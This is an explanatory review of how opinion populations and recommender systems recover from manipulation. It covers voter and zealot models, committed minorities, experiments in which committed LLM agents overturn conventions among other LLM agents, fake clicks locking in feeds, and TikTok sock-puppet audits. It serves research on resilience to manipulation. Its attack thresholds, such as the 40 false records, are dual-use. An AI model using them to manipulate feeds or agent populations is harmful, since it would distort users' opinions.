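If any agent can copy any other, $m$ rises when an update picks an agent at −1 and then a neighbour at +1 for it to copy, and falls when it picks them in the opposite order. Each happens with probability $(1-m^2)/4$, so the expected change is zero at every value of $m$, and there is no restoring force. An attack that moves 200 of 1,000 agents to +1 raises $m$ from −1 to −0.6, and the expected value of $m$ stays at −0.6 forever.

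No single population stays at $m = -0.6$. Chance moves the balance up and down until everyone agrees, which is an absorbing state. Since $m$ must end at −1 or +1 while its expected value stays at −0.6, the same attack ends in complete recovery (−1) with probability 0.8 and complete lock-in (+1) with probability 0.2. In general, an opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share, as Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) explain in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*. The average of many runs would therefore show a permanent displacement of 20 per cent, even though no individual run ends that way.

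From that split, 1,000 agents need about 500 rounds on average to agree and a million need about 500,000, so in a large population the effect of the push seems permanent. Agreement takes even longer if agents copy only those next to them. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (Mobilia, 2012) gives a time of order $N \ln N$ for agents on a flat grid and $N^2$ for agents on a line.

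### Forgetting by coin toss

In the noisy voter model, also known as the Kirman model, an updating agent copies a neighbour with probability $1-\lambda$ and otherwise picks an opinion by tossing a coin. A copied opinion has the expected value $m$ and a coin toss has the expected value zero, so the agent's expected opinion after the update is $(1-\lambda)m$. Before the update it was $m$. The average change is $-\lambda m$ per update of an agent, and since each agent updates once per round, $m$ itself changes at that rate:

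$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\lambda m, \qquad m(t) = m(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The effect of an attack decays exponentially, with a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$. If agents toss a coin in 5 per cent of their updates ($\lambda = 0.05$), the effect halves in about 14 rounds, whatever the size of the population.

The population forgets its original opinion as fast as it forgets the attack, because the coin pulls it toward an even split. If two copies of a population start at −1 and only one is attacked, the expected gap between them halves every 14 rounds. That counts as recovery by the disturb-and-release test, although both copies are drifting toward 0. If the coin were biased toward the truth, with expected value $b$, the drift would be $-\lambda(m-b)$ and both copies would settle at $b$ instead of 0. Such a coin would act as an anchor, as the evidence term does in the bounded-confidence models.

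Small groups behave differently from this average. With fewer than about $2/\lambda$ agents (40 in the example), the randomness of copying outweighs the coin tosses, so the group spends most of its time close to unanimity and occasionally switches sides. The effect of an attack still fades in expectation, but an observer would nearly always find a group that seemed settled on one side.

### Zealots as attackers and as anchors

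Zealots have much the same effect as coin tosses. If they make up a share $z$ of the population, an ordinary agent copies one of them with probability $z$, and the opinion it picks up depends on how many zealots there are on each side. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner show that with $Z_+$ zealots at +1 and $Z_-$ at −1, the magnetisation approaches

$$m^* = \frac{Z_+ - Z_-}{Z_+ + Z_-}$$

and its distance from $m^*$ shrinks at the rate $z$ per round. In the long run, the share of ordinary agents on the attackers' side equals the attackers' share of the zealots.

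Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 50 honest agents that never abandon the original opinion, perhaps because they check a reliable source every time. If 100 bots join, the population moves, with a half-life of five rounds, towards a state in which two thirds of the ordinary agents hold +1. After the bots leave, only the honest agents have a fixed opinion, so the population returns to −1 with a half-life of 14 rounds. After about 85 rounds, fewer than 1 per cent of the ordinary agents still hold the bots' opinion. If 200 of the 1,000 agents had been honest, the bots would have won over only a third of the others, and that share would have halved every three or four rounds once the bots left.

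These are averages, and the balance also fluctuates around them. With $Z$ zealots on each side in a much larger population, Mobilia and colleagues' formula for the long-run distribution of the magnetisation becomes

$$P(m) \propto (1-m^2)^{Z-1}$$

With one zealot on each side, every balance of opinion is equally likely. As the number on each side, $Z$, grows, the distribution becomes a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2Z+1}$. With fifty zealots on each side, the standard deviation is about 0.1, whether there are ten thousand ordinary agents or a million.

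The speed of recovery, however, depends on the zealots' share of the population. With 100 zealots, the half-life of the attack's effect is 7 rounds among 1,000 agents and about 7,000 rounds among a million. A few zealots can therefore guarantee that a huge population eventually recovers, but the recovery may be too slow to be useful.

If there are no honest zealots, a single bot eventually converts everyone, because it is the only agent that never changes its mind. If it leaves before then, the outcome depends on how many agents it has converted. In a population of 1,000, ten bots convert half of the others in 70 rounds on average, and 70 bots do so in ten rounds. If the bots then leave, the remaining agents keep copying each other and have an even chance of all ending up on the bots' side. Extra bots always help the attacker here, whereas under bounded confidence a very large group of zealots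 could win over fewer agents than a moderately sized one.

Zealots' influence also depends on their position. In simulations on a square grid, Mobilia and colleagues found that two opposing zealots placed side by side largely cancelled each other out, leaving the rest of the population close to agreement on one opinion or the other. Two opposing zealots placed far apart had much more influence. This suggests that a fact-checker who only replies directly to a bot may have little effect on distant agents.

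Honest zealots also lose much of their power when agents prefer like-minded neighbours. *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (Cheung, Liu and Szeto, 2021) models agents who drop all their links before each update. The updating agent then links with probability $q$ to each agent who shares its opinion and with probability $1-q$ to each agent who doesn't, and copies one of its new neighbours. If each side's zealots make up less than $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4q}$ of a large population, the population settles into a lopsided state that favours one opinion. With $q = 0.7$, this limit is about 14 per cent. The time the population takes to leave the lopsided state grows exponentially with the number of agents.

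Their rule can also describe a population in which 5 per cent are honest zealots and the bots have left. With $q = 0.7$, this population has an unstable point at which 58 per cent hold the attackers' opinion, +1. If the attack ends with 55 per cent at +1, everyone returns to −1, but if it ends with 60 per cent, the share climbs to about 90 per cent and stays there for that exponentially long time. Without the preference for like-minded agents, the honest zealots would undo either attack with a half-life of 14 rounds.

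### When each agent has a memory of its own

A recommender doesn't toss a coin. It tends to show people more of what they chose before. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, gave each agent a signal of this kind. With probability $1-\lambda$ an updating agent copies another agent, as before, and with probability $\lambda$ it copies its personal signal. The signal is +1 with probability

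$$\frac{c^{\,n_i}}{1+c^{\,n_i}}$$

where the memory $n_i$ is the number of past updates that left agent $i$ at +1 minus the number that left it at −1. The constant $c$ determines how strongly the signal responds to this record. With $c = 1$ the signal is a fair coin, which gives the noisy voter model again. With $c = 1.01$, an agent whose record favours +1 by 100 updates gets a +1 signal 73 per cent of the time, and with a margin of 300 it gets one 95 per cent of the time.

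De Marzo and colleagues started their agents with random opinions and no memories, and wrote $c = 1+\delta$ with a small $\delta$. Two things then grow. One is the average memory, which begins as a small accidental lean toward one opinion. The other is the spread of individual memories around this average. If the average reaches a size of about $1/\delta$ first, nearly all the signals point the same way and the population soon agrees. If the spread gets there first, some agents have signals that point to +1 while others have signals that point to −1. The two times are

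$$T_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{N}{2\delta}, \qquad T_{\text{spread}} = \frac{1}{\lambda\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right)$$

Only the first depends on the size of the population. Accidental leans are smaller in large populations and need longer to grow, so above a certain size the spread wins the race. Setting the two times equal gives this crossover size:

$$N^* = 2\delta\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\delta}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

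The next table gives $N^*$ for $\delta = 0.01$, along with De Marzo and colleagues' critical size for signals that respond almost completely to the first few choices.

| Weight of the personal signal, $\lambda$ | Slow signal ($c = 1.01$) | Fast signal ($c$ very large) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 500 million agents | 810,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,900 | 670 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 16 |

For a slow signal with $\lambda$ below one half, $N^*$ is too low, because agents in the smaller camp can still switch to the larger one after the spread dominates. The true limit is at least 10 billion agents at $\lambda = 0.1$ and at least 2,500 at $\lambda = 0.3$. The odds of agreement change gradually around all of these sizes. Having more options makes division easier. Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, simulated 10,000 agents who started with up to 10,000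 different opinions and had fast signals. They still agreed when the signal's weight was 0.04, but never did when it was 0.08. This threshold falls toward zero as the population grows.

The division lasts because each camp's memories keep confirming themselves. Consider an agent whose signal nearly always gives +1. Its memory changes on average by $(1-\lambda)m + \lambda$ per round, which is positive unless $m$ is below $-\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The same holds for the other camp with the signs reversed, so both camps survive as long as

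$$|m| < \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

In the noisy voter model, each agent in a divided population spends half its time on each side, whereas here a divided population is made up of two groups with settled and opposite habits.

This condition also shows what happens after an attack on a population with strong memories. Once the attackers have left, $m$ settles at the balance between agents whose memories favour +1 and agents whose memories favour −1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the majority gradually brings the victims back if the attack has reversed fewer than 29 per cent of the memories, everyone ends up on the attackers' side if it has reversed more than 71 per cent, and the population stays divided if the share is in between. With $\lambda$ at one half or more, no majority is large enough to bring the victims back.

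Even when the population recovers, it can take thousands of rounds. Suppose an attack has left 20 per cent of the agents with memories that favour +1 by 500 updates. With $\lambda = 0.3$, this lead shrinks by only about 0.12 per round, so it takes roughly 4,000 rounds to disappear. If the signal were a coin toss with the same weight, the attack's effect would halve every 2.3 rounds. Long memories give some protection before an attack, since an agent that has spent 1,000 rounds at −1 needs more than 1,000 updates at +1 before its signal changes sides. Old records never fade in this model. A system that gave them less weight would succumb to an attack sooner but also recover sooner.

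New populations have no such protection, and an attack on one can look harmless at first. While memories are still weak, De Marzo and colleagues' equations for the magnetisation and the average memory $n$ are

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \lambda\left(\frac{\delta n}{2} - m\right), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = (1-\lambda)\,m + \frac{\lambda\delta}{2}\,n$$

In a population of 100,000 agents that starts with an even split and no memories, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a brief attack raises the share at +1 from 50 to 70 per cent and stops. After 50 rounds the share has fallen back to about 51 per cent, so the population appears to have recovered. But by then each agent has added, on average, three or four more +1s than −1s to its memory, and this surplus grows by half a per cent per round. Under the same equations with the full formula for the signal, more than 90 per cent of the agents are at +1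 by round 1,000. Without the attack, the population would also have come to agree, but it would have been equally likely to agree on +1 or −1.

### Committed minorities

In the voter model, an agent gives up its opinion after one encounter with the other. Many people and programs are more reluctant to switch, and adding that reluctance to the model creates a tipping point. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies agents that can hold opinion A, opinion B, or both. In each encounter, one agent speaks and another listens. A speaker that holds both opinions voices either with equal probability. If the listener already holds the voiced opinion, both agents drop any other. Otherwise, the listener adds the voiced opinion to its own. An agent that holds only B therefore needs at least two encounters before it holds only A.

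Write $a$, $b$ and $u$ for the shares of agents who hold only A, only B, or both. Without any committed agents, Xie and colleagues' equations give

$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = u\,(a-b)$$

so whichever opinion is ahead increases its lead until everyone holds it. In the voter model the expected lead never changed. Here both kinds of agreement are stable, and the line $a = b$ separates their basins.

Suppose everyone starts at B except for a share $p$ of the population who are committed to A. If $p$ is below a critical share of about 9.8 per cent, the others settle into a state in which most of them still hold only B. Even just below the critical share, about 65 per cent of the population still hold only B. Random fluctuations would eventually carry a finite population over to A, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size. Just above the critical share, this state no longer exists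 and everyone ends at A, in a time that grows only as the logarithm of population size.

If the committed agents leave while B is still ahead, the rest return to B completely. A minority below the critical share can therefore do no lasting damage in a large population, however long it campaigns. A larger minority can, even if it leaves before everyone has converted. With 20 per cent committed, A overtakes B after about eight rounds. If the committed agents leave after seven rounds, 25 per cent of the population hold only A and 37 per cent only B, and B wins. If they leave after nine rounds, those figures are roughly reversed, and the remaining agents all convert to A.

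The critical share depends on how commitment varies among the agents. It ranges from 10 to 40 per cent in related models where commitment varies, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups. Each group first agreed on a name for a pictured face, and then bots that made up 15 to 35 per cent of the group began to insist on another name. The critical share there was about 25 per cent.

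### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tried the same thing with language models. They ran groups of 24 copies of one model, or 48 for Llama 3. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked the letter Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions (three for Llama 3), and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

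After a single interaction, the agents behaved almost like voters. Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched its partner's and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The agents had no significant preference in their first interaction, but with a longer record they became biased toward one letter. For all four models, most runs that started from empty memories ended in agreement on M, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention.

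They then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added agents committed to the other. They counted a convention as overturned when 95 per cent of recent interactions ended in a match. For most of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds. The smallest numbers of committed agents that succeeded were as follows.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
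|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents left the weak convention by themselves. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each setting was run only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The models differ so much that a critical share measured on one is a poor guide to the share for another.

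Ashery and colleagues do not report removing the committed agents after a convention had flipped, so the experiment did not directly test lock-in. A separate check gives a good indication, though. They started groups with no committed agents and every memory full of one letter, which is nearly the state that a completed takeover leaves behind. In three of the four models, the groups kept whichever letter they started with for as long as the runs lasted, so a takeover in those models would probably persist. Llama 3.1 groups kept M but abandoned Q immediately. A group that attackers had pushed from M to Q would therefore probably go back once they left, but only because Llama 3.1 is biased towards M.

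Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later examined withdrawal in *Indirect tipping*, using a mathematical model based on real language models. They recorded how likely each of four newer models was to choose each word, given every possible memory of up to three interactions, and put these probabilities into equations for a very large population. With three words to choose from, a committed group could stop early and still have the others converge on its word in 66 to 84 per cent of the cases where it could win at all, depending on the model. In 3 to 13 per cent of cases, stopping too soon left the population on the third word, which was neither the original nor the group's.

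Repair can also take far more effort than the attack did. In a population of DeepSeek-based agents choosing between two words, a committed minority of 3 per cent could move everyone from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63 per cent. Because of this asymmetry, called hysteresis, adding as many honest agents as there were attackers may achieve nothing. Flint and colleagues found many other word pairs with unequal thresholds, and the favoured word often depended on the model. To know whether a convention could be restored after an attack, an operator would have to measure how hard it is to move the population in each direction.

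## What happens when a recommender learns from the people it influences?

A news feed that learns from clicks can also change its users' views. After a manipulator leaves, users' genuine clicks may correct the feed, or the feed may already have shifted their views so far that their clicks confirm it. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca built a model simple enough to work out when each outcome occurs.

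### One reader and one feed

The model has a single reader, whose opinion $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and a feed that shows one headline at a time. Each headline $p$ is either +1 or −1, for example for or against a new law. After each headline, the reader's opinion becomes

$$x(t+1) = \alpha\,x(0) + \beta\,x(t) + \gamma\,p(t), \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights of the reader's initial leaning, their current opinion and the headline, respectively. The initial leaning never changes, so it acts as an anchor. A headline shifts the reader's opinion even if they don't click on it.

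The reader prefers headlines they agree with and clicks with probability $(1+xp)/2$. At an opinion of 0.4, the reader clicks on 70 per cent of positive headlines and 30 per cent of negative ones. The recommender records what share of the headlines it showed from each side got a click, and it never discards a record. It shows the side with the higher share with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other side with probability $\varepsilon$. In this model, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of exploration, not a confidence radius.

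If the positive side is ahead, the average headline value is $(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon$. Putting this into the opinion rule and solving for the point where the expected opinion stops changing gives $x_+$ below. The same steps give $x_-$ for a feed that favours the negative side.

$$x_{+} = \frac{\alpha\,x(0) + \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}, \qquad x_{-} = \frac{\alpha\,x(0) - \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

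At opinion $x$, the click rates on the two sides differ by exactly $x$. The reader's clicks therefore sustain a positive feed only if $x_+$ is above zero, and a negative feed only if $x_-$ is below zero. Both are true when

$$|x(0)| < \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,(1-2\varepsilon)$$

Readers with weaker leanings than this can lock into either feed, but for readers with stronger leanings, only the feed that matches their leaning can last.

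With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.4. A person leaning +0.3 who gets a negative feed settles near −0.07. They then click on 53 per cent of negative headlines and 47 per cent of positive ones, which keeps the feed negative. A person leaning +0.5 with the same feed settles near +0.07, so their click rates are reversed and eventually correct the feed.

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca tested the bound by simulating 1,000 readers at each of 21 initial leanings, with weights that put the bound at 0.45. The results matched it closely. But the formulas describe averages, and individual runs also depend on chance. In one simulation, the feed was mostly negative at first and then switched to positive, even though a negative feed could have sustained itself. Such switches become less likely as the record grows, because each new click changes the recorded shares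 less.

### Forty false records

Suppose a bot adds 40 false records to the history of the person leaning +0.3 before they read anything. It clicks on 20 negative headlines and ignores 20 positive ones, so the feed starts out negative. As genuine clicks come in, the recorded click rate for negative headlines falls from 100 per cent toward 53, and the rate for positive headlines rises from zero toward 47. At average click rates, the negative headlines always keep the higher recorded rate, so the feed stays negative permanently.

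For the person leaning +0.5, the shares cross after about 1,600 headlines, though the switch usually happens earlier by chance. The feed then turns positive, and the person settles at +0.6.

The same attack would fail against an established history. If the person leaning +0.3 had already seen 1,000 headlines from a positive feed, the recorded shares after the attack would be 72 per cent for positive headlines and 39 per cent for negative ones, so the feed would stay positive.

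A long history also makes damage harder to undo. After the bot's victim has seen 1,000 headlines, deleting all 40 false records does not help, because the genuine clicks alone now favour the negative side by 53 to 47. Counter-exposure, in which the operator shows this person only positive headlines, does help. It takes about 90 of them to put the positive side ahead, after which the positive feed sustains itself. If the person had already seen 10,000 headlines, it would take about 350.

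This lock-in also lowers the recommender's click rate. In the long run, the person clicks on 53 per cent of the headlines in the negative feed, but would click on 69 per cent of those in a positive feed. The recommender doesn't detect this difference because it compares positive and negative headlines only while the person holds the opinion that its own feed has produced. Occasional positive headlines are too few to shift that opinion to the point where the person would click on more of them.

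### What exploration costs

More exploration narrows the range of leanings that can lock in. For the person leaning +0.3, the numbers are as follows.

| Exploration $\varepsilon$ | Lock-in possible below | Clicks on a positive feed | Clicks on a negative feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 72.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 68.7% | 52.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 59.2% | cannot last |
| 0.50 (random feed) | 0 | 50.0% | – |

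To protect this person for good, $\varepsilon$ has to be above 0.2, which costs at least 7 clicks per 100 headlines compared with a positive feed at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca also found that the extra clicks are tied to the shift in opinion. If $\Delta$ is how far the feed moves a reader from where a random feed would leave them, the gain in click rate over a random feed is

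$$\frac{\alpha}{2\gamma}\,x(0)\,\Delta + \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\Delta^2$$

This formula doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so no amount of exploration gives the recommender the extra clicks without the shift.

A temporary burst of exploration loses far fewer clicks. If the feed becomes completely random after the victim's first 1,000 headlines, their opinion rises to +0.2 and they click on 60 per cent of positive headlines and 40 per cent of negative ones. The positive side takes the lead after about 400 headlines. Unlike counter-exposure, the burst doesn't require the operator to know which side is right. For a person whose feed was right all along, it loses about 75 clicks. These results assume that the false clicks have stopped.

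Lock-in also depends on the kind of recommender. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) analysed one that shows everybody an item matching the average of all users' current opinions. They proved that this system has a single stable equilibrium, provided that each user either has some attachment to an initial opinion or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who does. With one reader and the weights used above, the rule becomes $x(t+1) = 0.1\,x(0) + 0.9\,x(t)$, so the effect of an attack shrinks by a tenth with every item as the reader returns to their initial leaning. However, this recommender can show moderate items and has exact data on everyone's opinion. A recommender that estimates opinions from clicks may get them wrong, especially if some of the clicks are false.

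### Interests that run away

The reader's initial leaning limits the damage in these models. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied users with no such anchor. Their user has an interest $\mu_t(a)$ in each item $a$, which can be positive or negative and can grow without limit. For a finite set of items, the distance between the user's current and initial interests is

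$$\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \Big(\sum_a \big(\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The interests are weakly degenerate if this distance exceeds every limit at some point, and strongly degenerate if it goes to infinity and stays large. Weakly degenerate interests can still recover repeatedly, returning to normal between larger and larger swings.

In the simplest version of the model, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it from $\mu$ to $(1+k)\mu + b$. If an attack leaves a gap between the victim's interest and that of an identical user who was not attacked, each further showing multiplies the gap by $1+k$. The sign of $k$ therefore determines whether further showings repair the damage or entrench it. With $k = -0.05$ the gap halves about every 14 showings, and with $k = 0.05$ it doubles about as often. If the recommender stops showing the item, the gap stays the same,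 because interests in this model change only through exposure.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a user saw five of 100 items at a time and was more likely to click on items that interested them more. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a step between −0.01 and 0.01 that was specific to that item, and ignoring the recommendation changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Items with a positive step become more attractive with every click, so interest in them keeps moving away from zero. Items with a negative step become less attractive, which pulls interest back toward zero. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their theorem on strong degeneracy requires large interests to keep growing on average, which happens only with positive steps.

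A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly made those interests degenerate faster than two standard learning algorithms did, and much faster than random recommendations did. It always shows the items the user likes best, the user clicks on them, and the clicks make the user like them more. A less accurate recommender shows some items the user ignores. Predicting clicks accurately therefore doesn't protect against corrupted drift, because a perfectly accurate recommender would serve whatever interests an attack had left behind.

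Adding a little random error to the perfect recommender's estimates sped up degeneration, because the errors led it to items whose appeal grew faster than that of the initial favourites. Larger errors slowed degeneration. Even purely random recommendations only slowed it, because they still show every item in a fixed set infinitely often.

Jiang and colleagues recommend combining continual random exploration with a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time. If the pool grows more slowly, the number of times the recommender shows some item must grow without limit. In the simulations, the recommender fills 50,000 slots over 10,000 steps. This averages 500 showings per item for a fixed pool of 100, about 83 if the pool grows with the square root of time to 600 items, and about one if it grows steadily to 50,100. The square-root pool seemed to prevent degeneration for random recommendations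 and for one of the learning algorithms, but 10,000 steps may be too short to see the slow drift expected in theory. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge, one of the user's interests and the other of the items' step sizes, degenerated with every pool because they did not recommend most of the new items.

A growing pool limits how far any one interest can move, but doesn't reverse a move that has already happened. If an attack had drawn a user to conspiracy clips, the user would see those clips less often but still like them just as much.

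### Simulated shoppers

Studying effects on a whole market requires a model with more than one user. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 customers, starting from their real Amazon purchases. Each simulated customer chose from 20 recommended product categories with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently, mostly from popular products and their own past purchases. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on the simulated purchases.

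They measured how unevenly purchases were spread using the Gini coefficient, as Zeng and colleagues did for films. When the adoption rate rose from zero to one, the average coefficient within a customer's own purchases fell by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the algorithm, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. But for most algorithms, the coefficient for all customers together rose, by 28 per cent for LightGCN, as different customers increasingly bought the same products. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, which made individual purchases most even and left the overall concentration at full adoption about where it had been without recommendations. The lightest buyers' habits hardly changed under LightGCN or NeuMF.

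At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and all the others stopped selling. This resembles the absorbing state of films with no viewers, because a category outside the top 20 could not get back in. The simulation included no attack, but if a manipulator used fake purchases to push a category into the top 20, it would presumably stay there after the fake purchases stopped.

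The following year, the team revised its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening histories from the music site Last.fm and followed the simulations month by month. Within every run, at every adoption rate, individuals' consumption became less diverse over time, even though comparing the final states of different runs again suggested that recommendations made it more diverse. Higher adoption made each person's consumption more even at the start but did not stop the decline. Concentration across all customers still depended on the algorithm and the market. On Amazon, one algorithm raised the overall coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95, while the changes on Last.fm were mild.

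The adoption rates included zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. If individual diversity declines even then, at least part of the decline must come from the assumption that shoppers keep returning to what they and others have already bought. The diversity measure also ignores items a person hasn't consumed, so someone who buys just two products in equal amounts counts as perfectly diverse. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* notes that one apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from listeners dividing their time more evenly among familiar artists rather than finding new ones.

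The retraining schedule also affects recovery. After the first year, the recommender trained on the latest twelve months of data plus the original data from before the simulation. Fake purchases made during the simulation would therefore drop out of the training data after a year, although genuine purchases they had led to might replace them. Fake purchases in the original data would never drop out, because that data was used in every retraining.

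### Damage that averages hide

A survey of a whole population can miss large changes in its members. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, gave a large population the same opinion rule as Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, but let recommendations take any value on a continuous scale. In the case they solved exactly, each user gets one random recommendation $u$ and then sees it again and again. The user's opinion settles at

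$$w\,x(0) + (1-w)\,u, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

Suppose that initial opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve around zero. If $w = 0.1$, the final opinions also form a bell curve around zero, 91 per cent as wide as the original. A pollster would see little change, even though the typical user has moved by 1.27 times the original standard deviation. In the simulations, which included regular exploration, this mismatch was large when users had little attachment to their initial opinions and shrank as that attachment grew.

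To test for recovery, researchers have to compare the attacked population with its undisturbed copy person by person, because comparing overall distributions of opinion can miss the damage. If an attacker replaces every user's recommendation with another one drawn at random from the same bell curve, the two populations end up with identical distributions, but a typical user differs from their own double by the same 1.27 standard deviations.

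A recommender can also isolate users before a population-wide warning sign appears. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 social-media users who ignore posts too far from their own opinion and sometimes unfollow people they disagree with. When the platform recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, most users were cut off from opposing views before the population as a whole had polarised. Polarisation came later than with recommendations based on shared contacts, but was eventually stronger.

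Exploration is also less reliable with users like these, because random posts from beyond their confidence radius don't move them.

### People who can refuse

Real people sometimes notice that a feed is changing them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users whom a recommendation affects only if they click on it. If they don't click, their opinion moves back toward its initial value, though their friends may also influence it.

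Rossi, Polderman and Frasca assume that people absorb headlines without clicking, and call this conservative because it leaves confirmation bias out of how people take in news. For recovery from an attack, though, the assumption can be pessimistic. If ignored headlines have no effect and the reader drifts back instead, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's rule, the bound in the earlier example falls from 0.4 to about 0.19, and the person leaning +0.3 would correct the negative feed without help. The two assumptions therefore give opposite predictions about whether the same person recovers from the same attack. Measuring how much people absorb from headlines they scroll past would help decide between them.

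Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also gave the users in their model a defence. Whenever a user's opinion is more than a set distance from where it began, their probability of clicking drops by a fixed factor. If the platform keeps pushing the same view strongly enough, this probability falls to zero. Without social influence, the user's opinion then returns to where it began. The model gives the initial opinion at least as much weight as the influence of others, so the remaining distance at least halves with every item the user ignores.

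With social influence, recovery is only partial. If one person stops clicking while everybody else continues, the others' opinions still influence that person's opinion. When this influence is as strong as the person's attachment to their own initial opinion, they end up halfway between that initial opinion and the average opinion of their friends.

A user who adopts this defence gives up everything they might have enjoyed on the platform, because in this model the probability of clicking never rises again. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that it is still worthwhile for people who care enough about keeping their opinions. But while the defence helps the person recover, it does not correct the recommender, which would need new clicks to learn that the user had a reason for rejecting its recommendations.

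## How fast do real recommenders forget a bad history?

If someone borrows an account and spends an evening watching conspiracy clips, the feed may keep recommending them after the owner returns. The recommender has forgotten that history once its recommendations are the same as they would have been without it. Outside researchers can't read a platform's ranking code, so they test for forgetting with sock puppets, which are accounts run by a script. The script watches videos on one topic until they fill the feed, then changes its behaviour and records what the platform recommends next.

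Sock puppets, which are accounts run by scripts, let researchers study the recommender separately from its users' preferences. Watching conspiracy clips can't give a script a taste for them, so if its feed is slow to recover, the cause must lie in the platform. With human volunteers, researchers would have to work out whether the recommender was still pushing old material or the viewers had come to want it.

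However, these audits test only the memory attached to a single account. The puppet's own early viewing stands in for the manipulation, and researchers use few puppets to avoid disturbing other people's feeds. The audits therefore don't show how fast a platform recovers after bots have distorted the model that ranks videos for everyone.

### Skipping, rejecting and watching again

Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's mobile app with three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting. They ran the experiment five times per topic, in three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. Cooking and betting each grew to 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness to 38 per cent. In the feed of a fresh account that skipped everything,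 cooking made up 8.5 per cent, and fitness and betting 1.5 per cent each.

The team then cloned the account. The app reports each viewing to TikTok's servers, so the team recorded those reports, rewrote them to look as if they came from new accounts, and sent them again. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account and far more than fresh accounts did.

In the second phase, two clones skipped everything, while two others watched the topic's videos but marked each one "Not interested". A separate test on cooking gives a better measure of the effect because it included clones that kept watching. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of their feeds, compared with 16 per cent for clones that skipped and 4.75 per cent for clones that used the button. The 4.75 per cent was not significantly different from the share on a fresh account. These figures are averages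 over 200 videos during which the share was falling, so the feeds probably contained less cooking by the end. Even the clones that kept watching got less cooking than the 44.5 per cent of the first phase, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have exaggerated the effect of skipping.

Over the fifteen full runs, the button beat skipping in ten and did about equally well in the other five.

In the third phase, one clone from each pair started watching the topic again while the other kept skipping or rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the first clone received significantly more of the topic than the other.

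| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

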